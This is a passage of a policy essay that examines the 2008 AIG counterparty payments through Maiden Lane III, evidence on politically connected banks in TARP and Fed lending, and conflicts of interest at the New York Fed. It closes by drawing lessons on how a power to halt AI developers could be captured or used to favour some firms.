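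Under another option, the banks would have sold their CDOs to a new company and lent it part of the purchase price. Their loans would have absorbed losses before the New York Fed's did, giving the public more protection. An adviser told GAO that negotiating this could have taken a year or longer. Officials rejected the option without raising it with the banks, and chose to buy the CDOs outright.

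### Maiden Lane III and its arithmetic

The purchase worked as follows:

1. The New York Fed lent $24.3 billion to a new company, Maiden Lane III. AIG put in $5 billion, which would absorb the first losses. AIG borrowed that money from its Fed credit line.
2. Maiden Lane III bought CDOs with a face value of $62.1 billion, at prices that reflected the asset manager BlackRock's estimate of their market value on 31 October.
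3. The banks canceled their swaps on those CDOs, which ended the collateral calls, but kept the collateral they already held.
4. Income from the CDOs would repay the New York Fed first and AIG second. The New York Fed would then take 67 percent of any profit and AIG 33 percent.

The banks received $27.1 billion for the CDOs and kept $35.0 billion of collateral, which adds up to $62.1 billion, or par.

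The purchases on 18 and 22 December provide a smaller-scale check on whether the banks were paid in full. *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* (Baxter, 2010), the New York Fed general counsel's testimony to the House committee, gives a payment of $6.7 billion and collateral of $9.2 billion, a total of $15.9 billion against a face value of $16 billion. *AIG Discloses 2008 Troubled Derivatives Hand (AIG, BAC, GS, UBS, BCS)* (24/7 Wall St., 2010) gives more exact figures of $16.01 billion for face value and $9.15 billion for collateral, so the banks fell about 1 percent short of par. GAO attributes the shortfall across the whole deal to financing charges and some interest that the banks gave up.

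Some documents say that Maiden Lane III paid $29.6 billion for the CDOs. That was their estimated market value, $32.5 billion below par. AIG had posted $35.0 billion of collateral with the banks. If the banks had kept all of it and also received the full market value, they would have had $64.6 billion, $2.5 billion more than par. Maiden Lane III therefore paid $27.1 billion to the banks and returned $2.5 billion to AIG.

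The New York Fed gives slightly lower cash figures because the CDOs produced about $300 million of income, net of financing costs, before the sales closed. This explains a $300 million gap that puzzled James Kwak in his Baseline Scenario commentary, *The AIG-Maiden Lane III Controversy*.

| $ billion | To the banks | To AIG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed price | 27.1 | 2.5 | 29.6 |
| Income received before closing | −0.3 | – | −0.3 |
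| Cash paid at closing | 26.8 | 2.5 | 29.3 |

### Who got the money

Under pressure from Congress, AIG (2009) published the names of the banks in March 2009, four months after the deal. These six received the most cash:

| Bank | Cash from Maiden Lane III ($ billion) | Collateral AIG posted on its swaps from 16 September to 31 December 2008 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | 6.9 | 4.1 |
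| Goldman Sachs | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Merrill Lynch | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Deutsche Bank | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| UBS | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Calyon | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The second column leaves out collateral from before the rescue. Including all the collateral they kept, Société Générale received $16.5 billion, Goldman Sachs $14 billion and Merrill Lynch $6.2 billion, according to SIGTARP audit figures in Mind Over Market's *Audit* (2009). Société Générale and Goldman Sachs together got almost half of the total. That a French bank received more than Goldman Sachs counts against some critics' suspicion that the payments were a scheme to favor Goldman.

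About 76 percent of the money was public. GAO estimates that AIG posted collateral using $20.2 billion from its Fed credit line and $14.8 billion of its own. The $27.1 billion for the CDOs was also federally funded, bringing the public total to $47.3 billion.

The New York Fed wanted to keep the details quiet. The House report quotes an email of 11 November in which one of its officials told colleagues not to disclose the payment at par "unless absolutely necessary". The New York Fed's lawyers later deleted a sentence from AIG's draft securities filing saying that the banks had received 100 percent of par. Baxter says that the sentence was slightly inaccurate and that the filing still contained the numbers needed to calculate the result, as analysts and newspapers did at the time. This explains the deletion better than it explains the email. The New York Fed also supported AIG's request to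 keep the banks' names confidential, because AIG feared losing customers.

### Two days of telephone calls

AIG had tried for months to end the swaps at a discount. On 31 October the New York Fed told it to stop negotiating, according to the House report. When the Federal Reserve Board authorized Maiden Lane III, it expected the New York Fed to seek discounts. Some governors worried that paying par would look too generous.

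An adviser had prepared three estimates of what the banks might concede. The lowest was $1.1 billion, or 1.6 percent of face value. A flat 2 percent concession would have come to $1.3 billion on the slightly larger set of CDOs then under discussion. The highest estimate, which depended on how much collateral each bank had received, was $6.4 billion, or 9.6 percent.

New York Fed officials telephoned eight of the largest counterparties over two days in the first week of November. Their script had them ask for "a compelling offer" and remind the banks that they had benefited from AIG's rescue, but also describe participation as "entirely voluntary". The banks had until the close of business on Friday 7 November to respond. Only the Swiss bank UBS offered a concession, of 2 percent, if all the others agreed to the same.

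That Friday evening the staff recommended paying par. Geithner, who became Treasury Secretary two months later, "acquiesced" in the recommendation, according to *Statement of Neil Barofsky* (Barofsky, 2010), Barofsky's testimony as special inspector general. When auditors asked whether the staff felt they had received their "marching orders" from Geithner to pay par, one official answered "yes, absolutely". Baxter later told House investigators, "I don't know why we even bothered to ask."

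The banks remembered the calls differently. GAO obtained accounts from 14 of the 16 banks, and only five recalled being asked for a discount. One said it was still considering what to offer when the New York Fed dropped the request. Another, presumably UBS, said it had agreed to a 2 percent discount but was then told that officials had decided to pay par. Two said officials had implied that they might not receive emergency help in future if they refused. The New York Fed denied this.

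The officials' accounts also varied. They first told GAO that they had contacted all 16 banks, but later said they had contacted eight. Geithner testified that a majority of the 16 had rejected concessions, which is hard to reconcile with what the banks recalled.

The strongest defense of the decision is that officials faced a deadline, and they told GAO that missing it would have cost more than the best discount they could hope for. That is believable, because the adviser's highest estimate of the discount was $6.4 billion, and AIG's collapse would have done far more damage than that. Officials also had reason to think the loan was safe without a discount. In the adviser's worst case, the CDOs would have lost 57 percent of their face value, leaving about $27 billion to cover a $24.3 billion loan.

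But the deadline doesn't explain why officials waited until the last few days to ask the banks for a discount, when they had been working on the design since September. It also doesn't explain why they gave up before some banks had replied. Officials told GAO that they had no coherent way to work out a fair discount, although their adviser had given them three methods.

### Were the banks already protected?

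Baxter argued that the New York Fed had almost no bargaining power. It had rescued AIG less than two months earlier, so the banks would not have believed a threat to let the company fail. Hinting at such a threat might also have led the rating agencies to downgrade AIG immediately. In most cases, he said, a bank's CDOs and collateral were together worth at least par. If AIG had gone bankrupt, the bank could have kept the collateral, sold the CDOs at market value and lost nothing, so it had no reason to accept 98 cents on the dollar.

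Goldman Sachs is the best-documented example. It reproduces an audit passage covering about $13.9 billion of its swaps that Maiden Lane III ended. The bank valued the underlying CDOs at $4.3 billion, so it put its potential loss at $9.6 billion. It held $8.4 billion of AIG's collateral and had bought protection from other firms for slightly more than the remaining $1.2 billion. By the bank's own figures, the CDOs, collateral and protection together covered the full $13.9 billion. It had also sold matching protection to its clients, so any discount it gave the New York Fed would have been a direct loss.

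The auditors doubted that this protection would have worked if AIG had failed. Goldman Sachs might not have been able to sell the CDOs even for $4.3 billion, and the firms that had sold it protection might have been in trouble themselves. Goldman Sachs replied that it expected most or all of those firms to pay, and that the auditors had said only that it "might" have had trouble collecting. It also called the risk of further falls in value "a moot point", given the government's backing for AIG. Columbia Journalism Review objected that this risk was the central issue, because the bank was safe from it only as long as the government backed AIG.

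GAO's figures make Baxter's "in most cases" look too strong for the period just before the calls. On 24 October, ten of the 14 banks with collateral agreements held less collateral than their CDOs had lost in value. Four of the ten were within 8 percent of full cover, and the other six had less than 80 percent of it. AIG posted more collateral before the sales closed, so Baxter's claim may fit the closing dates better. The New York Fed cautioned that the CDOs rarely traded, which made any valuation uncertain.

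Some banks told GAO that they still worried about AIG, and so did investors. On 7 November, three-year insurance against an AIG default cost about $3.4 million a year for every $10 million of debt, around 43 times the price in January. If the banks were as safe as Baxter said, they had little reason to concede anything. But New York Fed officials also told GAO that a discount was justified because the deal would relieve the banks of a risky partner. Both arguments can be partly true, since some banks had much better protection than others, but the second implies that at least some had a reason to bargain.

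Barofsky's main reply is that $20.2 billion of the banks' collateral came from the Fed. Without it, the banks would have held $14.8 billion against a $32.5 billion fall in value, less than half of what they needed. An AIG bankruptcy would probably have pushed CDO prices lower still. The banks were in a strong position in November largely because of the public loan in September.

Baxter is mostly right that the New York Fed had a weak bargaining position in November, but Barofsky is right that public money had created it. It had far more leverage before it lent to AIG, when the banks faced a real prospect of AIG going bankrupt. After the loan, AIG could go on paying them in full. Barofsky found that the Fed had made no contingency plan in case private lenders backed out, so it had little time to think about conditions, and asking the banks for a concession in those few hours would have been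 difficult.

Some critics thought the government could still credibly threaten bankruptcy in November. Kwak cites Robert Pozen's argument that it could have put only the Financial Products unit into bankruptcy. The obvious problem was that the parent had guaranteed the unit's obligations. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, accepted that the parent would default too, but thought the insurance subsidiaries could survive without it. Given the state of markets two months after Lehman failed, testing that theory would have been a serious gamble for a discount of a few percent.

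### How equal treatment gave each bank a veto

New York Fed officials told the auditors that treating all the counterparties equally was a "core value" of their organization. They would not pay one bank less than another, or treat American and foreign banks differently. Barofsky pointed out that this let each major bank effectively veto a discount from any of the others. UBS was willing to take 98 percent of par, but it got 100 percent because other banks refused a discount.

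Requiring every bank to agree can make a deal unlikely even when each bank would probably accept a discount. Suppose each of eight banks has an 80 percent chance of accepting a small discount, and they decide independently. The chance that all eight accept is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. With 16 banks, it is below 3 percent.

The French banks, Société Générale and Calyon, were the hardest to persuade. New York Fed officials said that the French regulator had told them forcefully that French law barred the banks from taking less than par unless AIG was bankrupt. The officials did no legal analysis of their own. French regulators later told Barofsky's office that they considered the proposal a violation of French law, but that an exception was possible and they had not "slam[med] the door". The regulators would have wanted open, high-level talks and probably agreement from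 every counterparty. A French banking official also told GAO that a bank's liability would depend on the circumstances, including whether all creditors took part. Geithner testified that the French legal problem was not the deciding factor.

Officials could have treated the banks equally without paying par, by asking all of them for a 2 percent discount. UBS and the French regulators wanted something close to that. The equal-treatment rule let any one bank block a discount because officials combined it with voluntary participation and a deadline a few days away, and approached the banks separately. Barofsky contrasted these calls with a meeting a few weeks earlier, at which the Treasury and the Fed had persuaded nine large banks to accept $125 billion of TARP money. Nobody called AIG's counterparties together in that way, though he conceded that it was impossible to know whether doing so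 would have saved any money.

The rule also equalized only the price the banks received. Barofsky used the collateral each bank held to estimate the market value of its securities, which came to about 40 cents on the dollar for Goldman Sachs and 66 cents for UBS, so par was arguably worth more to Goldman Sachs. That comparison probably overstates the difference the November deal made, since both banks already held collateral against much of the loss. Still, the banks' risks differed widely. The New York Fed's adviser estimated that in an extreme downturn one bank's CDOs would lose 75 percent of their value and another's only 1 percent. The adviser also thought one bank would probably have been content without any deal. Some of the American banks had also received TARP money, while the French banks had not.

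The New York Fed also treated the banks unequally in smaller ways. The first eight could suggest changes to the contract, mostly technical ones, while the rest had to accept or reject it as written.

Officials had a good reason to treat the banks equally, since negotiating with each one separately would have taken time they didn't have. Equal treatment also protected each bank from favoritism toward another. But it left open whether the banks as a group were getting too much. AIG's shareholders had given up most of their company, while the banks that had chosen to rely on AIG's promises lost almost nothing.

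### Should the New York Fed have used its power over the banks?

The New York Fed supervised several of the counterparties, and some critics thought it should have used that position to force a discount. Baxter called this an abuse of power. He argued that a supervisor with no grounds to act against a bank should not threaten to do so, or promise the bank special treatment, to get a better price in a commercial deal. Forcing a discount this way would also have been unfair, because the banks under Fed supervision would have had to give up money while foreign banks outside its reach would not.

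Baxter's objection is strong, because a bank cannot easily challenge a threat that an official makes over the telephone, and an official who can make such threats for a good cause can also make them for a bad one. Barofsky accepted that supervisors could abuse their leverage, but noted that they had used it openly in the TARP meeting. He thought they could have pressed the banks as a group without threatening any of them. That answers part of Baxter's objection, although a bank is never wholly free to refuse its supervisor's request. And if the two banks that told GAO about implied threats were right, someone at the New York Fed had already made the kind of threat that Baxter objected to.

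Baxter's preferred remedy was a new legal procedure for winding up large financial firms outside ordinary bankruptcy, which would have let the government impose losses on creditors and counterparties under set rules. No such procedure existed for AIG in 2008.

### What the $6.6 billion gain leaves open

Officials had judged the New York Fed's loan to Maiden Lane III safe, and the company repaid it with interest in June 2012. It sold its last securities in August. The New York Fed reported a net gain to the public of about $6.6 billion. It put the total at $9.4 billion, including $1.3 billion of interest, when it added the gain from Maiden Lane II, a similar company that bought mortgage securities from AIG's insurance subsidiaries.

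The Mercatus Center's *The New York Fed's False Assertion of AIG Bailout Profits* objects that this calculation starts from the discounted price Maiden Lane III paid and ignores the collateral. Even if the whole $6.6 billion was the New York Fed's 67 percent share of the profit, the total profit was only about $10 billion, so Maiden Lane III would have collected roughly $40 billion on securities for which the banks had received $62.1 billion. The House report adds that if the swaps had still been in force, the banks would have had to return collateral to AIG as the CDOs recovered.

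The critics are right that the gain covers only one part of the rescue, but their alternative assumes that AIG could have survived long enough to get its collateral back. In January 2011, AIG also repaid the Fed credit line that had funded much of the collateral, although it had used $40 billion from the Treasury to pay down part of it. Whether the banks should have taken a haircut is still an open question. If all 16 had accepted UBS's 2 percent haircut, Maiden Lane III would have paid about $1.2 billion less for the same securities.

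## Did well-connected firms fare better in 2008?

The disputes over Lehman and AIG depend on what a few officials were thinking, and the record on that is inconclusive. Hundreds of smaller banks also asked for government money during the crisis, enough for economists to compare politically connected banks with unconnected ones. But a connected bank may do better because it has influence, or because officials know it well and can judge it accurately. Large banks at the center of the financial system also tend to have more connections, and officials have more reason to save them.

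### Applications for TARP capital

The best sample comes from the Capital Purchase Program, the part of TARP through which the Treasury bought shares in banks. The program invested $204.9 billion in 707 institutions between October 2008 and December 2009. Each bank sent a two-page application to its regulator, which passed successful applications to the Treasury for a final decision.

Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, searched the filings of the 600 listed institutions that could apply and found out, for 537 of them, whether they had. They excluded the eight very large firms that received the first investments, because the Treasury might have funded those firms whatever their connections. Of the remaining 529 firms, 424 applied and 337 of those were approved.

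| Type of connection | Share of the 529 firms | Approved, connected firms | Approved, other firms | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 29.9% | 86.0% | 76.6% | 9.1 points |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance subcommittee | 23.4% | 85.3% | 77.6% | 6.3 points |
| Lobbying on finance, banking or bankruptcy | 6.8% | 91.7% | 79.3% | 7.6 points for each standard deviation of spending |

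Each standard-deviation increase in campaign contributions to members of the same subcommittees added 5.0 points. The lobbying figures rest on only about 36 firms, so a few different decisions would have changed them noticeably. The figures for directors are more reliable because about 158 firms had a connected director.

The gap looks larger when measured by refusals, which are the closest thing in these data to a burden. Regulators and the Treasury turned down 23.4 percent of applicants without a connected director and 14.0 percent of those with one, a rate about 40 percent lower. However, a refused bank could continue its business, whereas an AI halt would stop part of a developer's business.

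Connected banks might have fared better only because they were better or more important banks, so Duchin and Sosyura controlled for size, age, exposure to bad loans and the six qualities that regulators rate when they examine a bank, such as its capital and earnings. The ratings are confidential, so Duchin and Sosyura had to estimate them from published accounts, without knowing everything an examiner would learn by visiting the bank. Their results held up under these controls, and also when they compared banks of similar size in the same state and used a statistical measure of how much each bank's distress would endanger the system.

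The most useful check used placebo connections, which should have made no difference if real connections worked through political influence. These included a director with the right background who had left before 2008, a House member who had left the finance committee, lobbying of agencies that had no part in the program, and donations to challengers who lost. None had much effect on approvals. This makes it less likely that connected banks were simply better run. It does less to rule out the possibility that a bank's situation changed in 2008 and led it to seek both connections and capital.

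Duchin and Sosyura also found that the Treasury's investments in connected banks did worse than its other investments. If connections had helped officials choose well, for example because a former regulator on the board gave them reliable information about a bank, these investments should have done better. After the program, the most connected 25 percent of recipients had quarterly returns on assets 0.2 percentage points lower than the least connected 25 percent, and quarterly stock returns 1.4 points lower. The gap in return on assets is substantial, because the median bank in the sample earned only 0.53 percent a quarter. The two groups had performed about equally well before the program.

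This is fairly good evidence against the view that connections mainly conveyed information. It is not conclusive, because the Treasury was trying to stabilize the banking system, and an official with that goal might reasonably support a bank with poor prospects.

The case of OneUnited Bank of Boston shows how influence could work. By late September 2008 the bank had run out of capital and was under a regulatory order over poor lending and abuses of management pay. In December it received $12 million from the program. Representative Barney Frank of Massachusetts, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged writing a provision into the TARP law to help OneUnited and recommending the bank to regulators. The bank missed all its dividend payments to the Treasury in 2009 and 2010. Auditors also documented outside inquiries about the applications of 56 firms but did not name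 the firms.

Even so, most unconnected applicants got their money, and a gap of nine percentage points is detectable only across hundreds of decisions. Among ten firms, it would mean less than one extra approval, so a statistical test like this could not detect favoritism toward one of a handful of frontier developers.

### Close elections as a test of cause

Vukovic (2021) argues in *The politics of bailouts* that the earlier studies linking lobbying to TARP money, including work by Blau, Brough and Thomas, do not show that lobbying caused banks to receive the money. Banks choose whether to lobby, and they lobby more when they expect to benefit. Risky banks may also lobby more and need more rescuing, in which case risk would explain both the lobbying and the rescues.

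Vukovic's solution uses the congressional elections of November 2008, which fell in the middle of the bailout. When a race is decided by less than 1 percent, the outcome is largely luck. Banks with ties to the winners of such races should therefore be similar, on average, to banks with ties to the losers. If the winners' banks then get more money, the connection is the likely reason. Ties here include donations, lobbying and executives who had held senior government jobs.

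Vukovic found that a narrow election win by a politician with ties to a bank raised that bank's bailout by about 13 percent on average. A second analysis used the number of narrow winners each firm had ties to, and found that ties to about 12 more winners were associated with a 19 percent larger bailout.

The design deals with self-selection better than Duchin and Sosyura could, but it covers only connected firms that received money, so it cannot show whether unconnected banks were unfairly refused. The 264 firms appear as 2,650 pairs of a firm and a politician, about ten for each firm, so the evidence is weaker than the number of observations suggests. Election results also could not have affected the Treasury's largest bank investments, which it announced on 14 October, about three weeks before the vote.

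The two studies have different weaknesses but found effects in the same direction, so together they are better evidence of a modest advantage for connected banks than either is alone.

### Lobbying and loans from the Fed

Members of Congress unsurprisingly tried to influence TARP, since Congress had created it. The Fed is more insulated from Congress, but Blau's *Central Bank Intervention and the Role of Political Connections* finds that firms that lobbied were also more likely to get the Fed's emergency loans.

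This seems to conflict with GAO's *Federal Reserve Bank Governance*, which reports no evidence of a systemic bias toward particular eligible institutions in the Fed's emergency programs. Borrowers with a link to a Reserve Bank director faced the same terms as other borrowers.

Both findings can be true. GAO asked whether the Fed applied its rules evenly to eligible firms, whereas Blau asked which firms ended up with loans. Many of the programs were open to any institution that met published criteria, and firms chose whether to borrow. Large securities dealers borrow and lobby a great deal, which would produce Blau's result without any official favoring them. The rules themselves could also have suited well-connected firms, and an audit of how evenly officials applied them would not reveal that.

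### What investors expected of Geithner

*The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) examines share prices after news in November 2008 that President-elect Barack Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury Secretary. It measures *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's gain or loss not explained by the movement of comparable shares. Financial firms with a prior connection to Geithner had abnormal returns of about 6 percent after the first full day of trading and about 12 percent after ten days. The same firms had abnormal losses when news broke that problems with his taxes might derail his confirmation.

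Late November 2008 was full of other news about banks, which could have lifted the connected firms by coincidence. The reversal matters because coincidence less easily explains why they also fell on news about Geithner's taxes. In a May 2013 draft, Acemoglu and colleagues measured connections by whether a firm had its headquarters in New York City, by Geithner's meetings in 2007 and 2008, and by the non-profit boards he sat on. The result held for each measure, although the draft put the ten-day gain at around 15 percent. A New York headquarters is a loose connection, and investors might have expected Geithner to understand New York banks' problems without expecting him to favor anyone he knew.

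These prices show what investors expected, which can be wrong, and don't show that Geithner did anything for the firms. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the gains may reflect an expectation that he would rely on advice from a small network of financial executives at a time when officials had unusual discretion. An official can do this in good faith. In an emergency, people call whoever they know and trust, and the resulting policy may fit the problems of those contacts' firms.

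Similarly, New York Fed staff consulted General Electric, whose chief executive sat on the New York Fed's board, when designing a program to support the market for commercial paper, the short-term debt of large companies. Officials told GAO that they chose firms to consult regardless of such ties, and leaving out General Electric would have been odd because it was one of the largest issuers of this debt. The company later used the program.

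### Reserve Bank directors and the Friedman case

Each Reserve Bank's board of directors includes both bankers and outsiders. Class A directors represent the region's member banks, which also elect the Class B directors. Class C directors are meant to be more independent, and Federal Reserve Board policy bars them from owning shares in a *bank holding company*, a company that controls a bank. GAO identified at least 18 current and former directors, from nine Reserve Banks, with ties to institutions that used an emergency program.

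The most controversial case was that of the chairman of the New York Fed's board, whom GAO described but did not name. American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* identified him as Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs who still sat on its board and owned its shares. These ties were allowed when he became a Class C director in January 2008, because Goldman Sachs was then an investment bank outside the Fed's supervision. Goldman Sachs became a bank holding company on 21 September, which made him ineligible.

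In October the New York Fed asked the Federal Reserve Board for a waiver to keep Friedman as chairman, without consulting its own full board. It wanted to keep him because its board already had a vacancy and a new chairman would be hard to find during the crisis. By late November it also expected Geithner to leave for the Treasury, and Friedman would lead the search for his successor. When Friedman asked about the waiver in December, the New York Fed's general counsel told him to treat the eligibility rules as suspended until the Federal Reserve Board decided.

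While the request was pending, Friedman acquired more Goldman Sachs shares through an automatic purchase plan. Neither the New York Fed nor the Federal Reserve Board knew this when the Board granted a one-year waiver in January 2009. He resigned in May.

GAO documented that Friedman stayed on as chairman of the New York Fed's board after the rules had made him ineligible. During those months, AIG's counterparties were paid at par, and Goldman Sachs was among the largest recipients, which explains the suspicion of favoritism. But GAO did not find that Friedman's staying on won Goldman Sachs a better deal. It found no evidence that directors took part in authorizing emergency programs, setting their terms or approving borrowers. Judging by the minutes, boards discussed the programs only after the public had heard of them. Because of Friedman's position, the Federal Reserve Board, rather than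 the New York Fed, reviewed Goldman Sachs's application to become a bank holding company.

The firms of two other New York Fed directors fared very differently in 2008. JPMorgan Chase, led by Jamie Dimon, bought Bear Stearns with the New York Fed's help. Lehman, led by Richard Fuld, got no rescue, so a seat on the board was clearly not enough to save a firm. As Lehman weakened, Geithner and the board's chairman discussed what to do about Fuld, who was a Class B director. They worried that recusal would not remove the appearance of a conflict, and that a public resignation might hasten Lehman's collapse. According to Fed officials, Fuld resigned voluntarily before the bankruptcy.

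### Waivers for staff

Staff were closer to the rescue decisions than directors were. A federal criminal law generally bars New York Fed employees from working on a matter that would directly affect their own investments, unless they get a waiver. GAO's *Federal Reserve System*, a 2011 audit of the emergency programs, describes a waiver for a senior official who held shares in AIG and General Electric and was helping to make decisions about both. Geithner granted it on 19 September 2008, three days after the Federal Reserve Board approved the AIG loan.

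Senator Bernie Sanders identified the official as William Dudley, who succeeded Geithner as president of the New York Fed in January 2009. A New York Fed spokesman replied that Dudley had sold the shares after becoming president, the San Francisco Chronicle reported.

The New York Fed's chief ethics officer had recommended the waiver because the official's work was critical and the two holdings made up less than 5 percent of his financial assets. A forced sale might also have broken securities law, because he had inside information about the companies, and it would have looked bad if the New York Fed's actions then moved the share price. Geithner was to make the final decisions about both companies.

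These reasons are sensible, and GAO did not judge whether the waiver was appropriate. Still, recusal would have avoided the legal problem with a sale, but it would have removed a senior official in the worst week of the crisis. An AI overseer could face the same choice if one of its few technical experts owned shares in a developer.

GAO found that employees who asked to keep such investments generally could. Of 12 who had reported holdings related to the programs, the ethics office made four sell.

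### Advisers with several roles

The New York Fed lacked the staff to value AIG's assets, so it hired private firms, which had broader conflicts of interest than its own employees. Through 2010 it awarded almost two-thirds of its contracts for the emergency programs without competition, including eight of the ten largest. It cited urgency and openly preferred firms that it or the rescued companies had worked with before, because they could start faster. Connections therefore helped firms win this business, and the Fed's stated reason was partly reasonable, but some of the contracts outlasted the emergency by years.

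The New York Fed hired Morgan Stanley in the autumn of 2008 to advise on the AIG credit line, while the bank was borrowing heavily from the Fed to survive. Morgan Stanley earned $108.4 million for the advice. At the end of 2008, it held at least $1.4 billion of stock in nine of AIG's counterparties, and they held about $1.1 billion of stock in Morgan Stanley.

BlackRock valued the securities that Maiden Lane III bought from AIG's counterparties. One counterparty, Merrill Lynch, owned about 44 percent of BlackRock's common stock. This conflict of interest mattered less because the banks got par whatever the valuation, and a higher valuation would only have increased the refund to AIG. But the New York Fed's advisers also helped design the deal, and GAO learned that officials had not considered these cross-holdings. The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, by contrast, ruled out BlackRock for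 work on a lending commitment to Bank of America because that bank owned a large stake in BlackRock.

Advisers on the credit line asked for at least 142 waivers to do other work related to AIG, such as advising companies that wanted to buy parts of it. The New York Fed granted most of them, usually on condition that separate teams did the work and did not share information. It refused some, including one for an adviser that had helped the New York Fed plan the sale of an AIG business and then wanted to help finance the buyer. GAO reconstructed the total from the advisers' records because the New York Fed did not begin tracking the requests until about January 2010, some 16 months after the rescue.

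The New York Fed had conflicting interests because it had lent to both AIG and Maiden Lane III. In two cases it passed up gains of as much as $660 million for Maiden Lane III because pursuing them would have hurt AIG. Officials thought this served the public interest overall, and they may have been right. But when an authority has a financial stake in a firm's survival, other firms have reason to doubt that it will treat them equally.

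### What changed afterwards

In January 2009 the Treasury restricted lobbyists' contacts with officials about applications for bailout money. It also issued interim rules requiring its contractors to disclose conflicts of interest and agree on a plan to manage them. The New York Fed adopted a policy on outside contractors in May 2010, but GAO found that the policy gave too little guidance on conflicts. The New York Fed also began recording calls from directors after a former director, whose company was negotiating with it over Bear Stearns assets, contacted staff he knew.

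The Friedman case led the Federal Reserve Board to write a policy for directors whose shareholdings unexpectedly become impermissible. GAO made four recommendations about directors in 2011 and now lists them all as implemented. Reserve Banks have published their bylaws, which set out directors' roles and the limits on their involvement in supervision. A Reserve Bank that wants a waiver for a director must have its own board vote on the request before sending it to Washington.

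The Federal Reserve Board's guide for directors strongly discourages such waivers "except under the most exigent and extraordinary circumstances". The autumn of 2008 fits that exception fairly well. Under the new rules, the New York Fed could still have asked to keep Friedman, but his fellow directors would have had to vote on the request first.

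## How could a power to halt AI developers be used to favor some and punish others?

The evidence from 2008 is mostly about officials giving out money, whereas a halt burdens the firms it applies to. Firms have often tried to get governments to burden their competitors. Economists have studied these efforts in industries such as trucking and medicine, and their work helps predict who would want to misuse a power to halt AI developers, and how.

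### Why a firm would want its rival regulated

*Regulatory capture* happens when special interests, often the regulated industry itself, come to steer regulation. Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then operates mainly for its benefit. He thought an industry with political power would usually prefer control over new competitors to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. For example, by the time he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, had not allowed any new major carrier since it began work in 1938.

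Stigler's study of trucking is a closer parallel to an AI halt. By the early 1930s trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads, and every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train, a difference that road wear cannot explain. Across the 48 states, weight limits were stricter where railroads carried freight over short distances and so were more exposed to competition from trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were better, so the railroads were not the only influence, and some of the others, such as road quality, were legitimate.

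Stigler's general claim goes further than cases like this can support. An essay in ProMarket, written fifty years after Stigler's article, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a less absolute version of the claim, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He pointed out that rules with real safety benefits can also protect large firms. For example, the Food and Drug Administration requires expensive proof that a new drug is safe and effective, which established companies can afford more easily than small ones. A halt on an AI model could likewise improve safety while also helping a competitor.

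A firm can gain from regulation even if its rival survives. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare raising a competitor's costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive a competitor out. Predatory pricing loses money now in return for uncertain profits later. A competitor with higher costs cuts its output quickly, so the other firm can raise its price or take more of the market at once. In their model of one dominant firm and many small rivals, the strategy is sure to pay if:

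*rise in rivals' marginal cost > rise in dominant firm's average cost × [1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s)]*

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, *m* is the dominant firm's market share, and *d* and *s* measure how strongly customers' demand and the rivals' supply respond to price. If the dominant firm has half the market and *d* and *s* are both 1, the bracket equals 3. A testing rule that adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost then raises its profit if the rule adds more than $3 to its rivals' marginal cost. A halt on one rival adds nothing to the dominant firm's costs, so the firm profits from any rise in the rival's costs. The model doesn't closely match the frontier AI market, which has a few large developers, but in either kind of market a burden on only one competitor is attractive to the others.

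Self-interested firms often have sincere allies. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal alcohol when the bars were shut. Similarly, researchers who think an AI model is dangerous and a competitor who wants it off the market could both support a halt without coordinating or even agreeing with each other. The competitor's interest is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but the researchers may still be right.

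*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says regulatory capture is more likely in AI because innovation is fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms they regulate. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the companies for it, and the companies have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this need not involve corruption, and that other groups could also capture an AI regulator, including lawyers, media companies and other professions that AI threatens. Those groups would presumably want to slow every frontier developer, so pressure to halt only one is more likely to come from its competitors or from officials with a grudge.

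### Choosing whom to halt

A law that allows halts needs a threshold to decide which models it covers, and an overseer could set the threshold so that it covers only one firm. If one developer uses the most computing power and another's model scores highest on tests of hacking ability, the overseer could choose which of them to cover by choosing which measure to use. Every developer below the threshold would gain. If the threshold is public, outsiders can see that only one firm is above it. The overseer may not have singled out that firm on purpose, because the most capable model could be the only one above any sensible threshold for its first few months.

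If the threshold is secret, an outsider can't check even that much. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains that under a US executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may see the assessments "as appropriate". Proposals for AI kill switches have similar gaps. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) finds it unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

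An overseer could also test one firm's models harder than another's. For example, two models might be equally unsafe, each giving dangerous help in one of every thousand attempts to trick it. Testers who make 100 attempts on one model have about a 10 percent chance of getting that help at least once. If they make 2,000 attempts on the other, the chance is about 86 percent. An outsider would see a flaw in the heavily tested model and none in the other, although the only difference was the testers' effort. The developer of the less-tested model would benefit, perhaps without knowing why. To detect this, the outsider would need to know how many attempts the testers made on each model and what tools they used.

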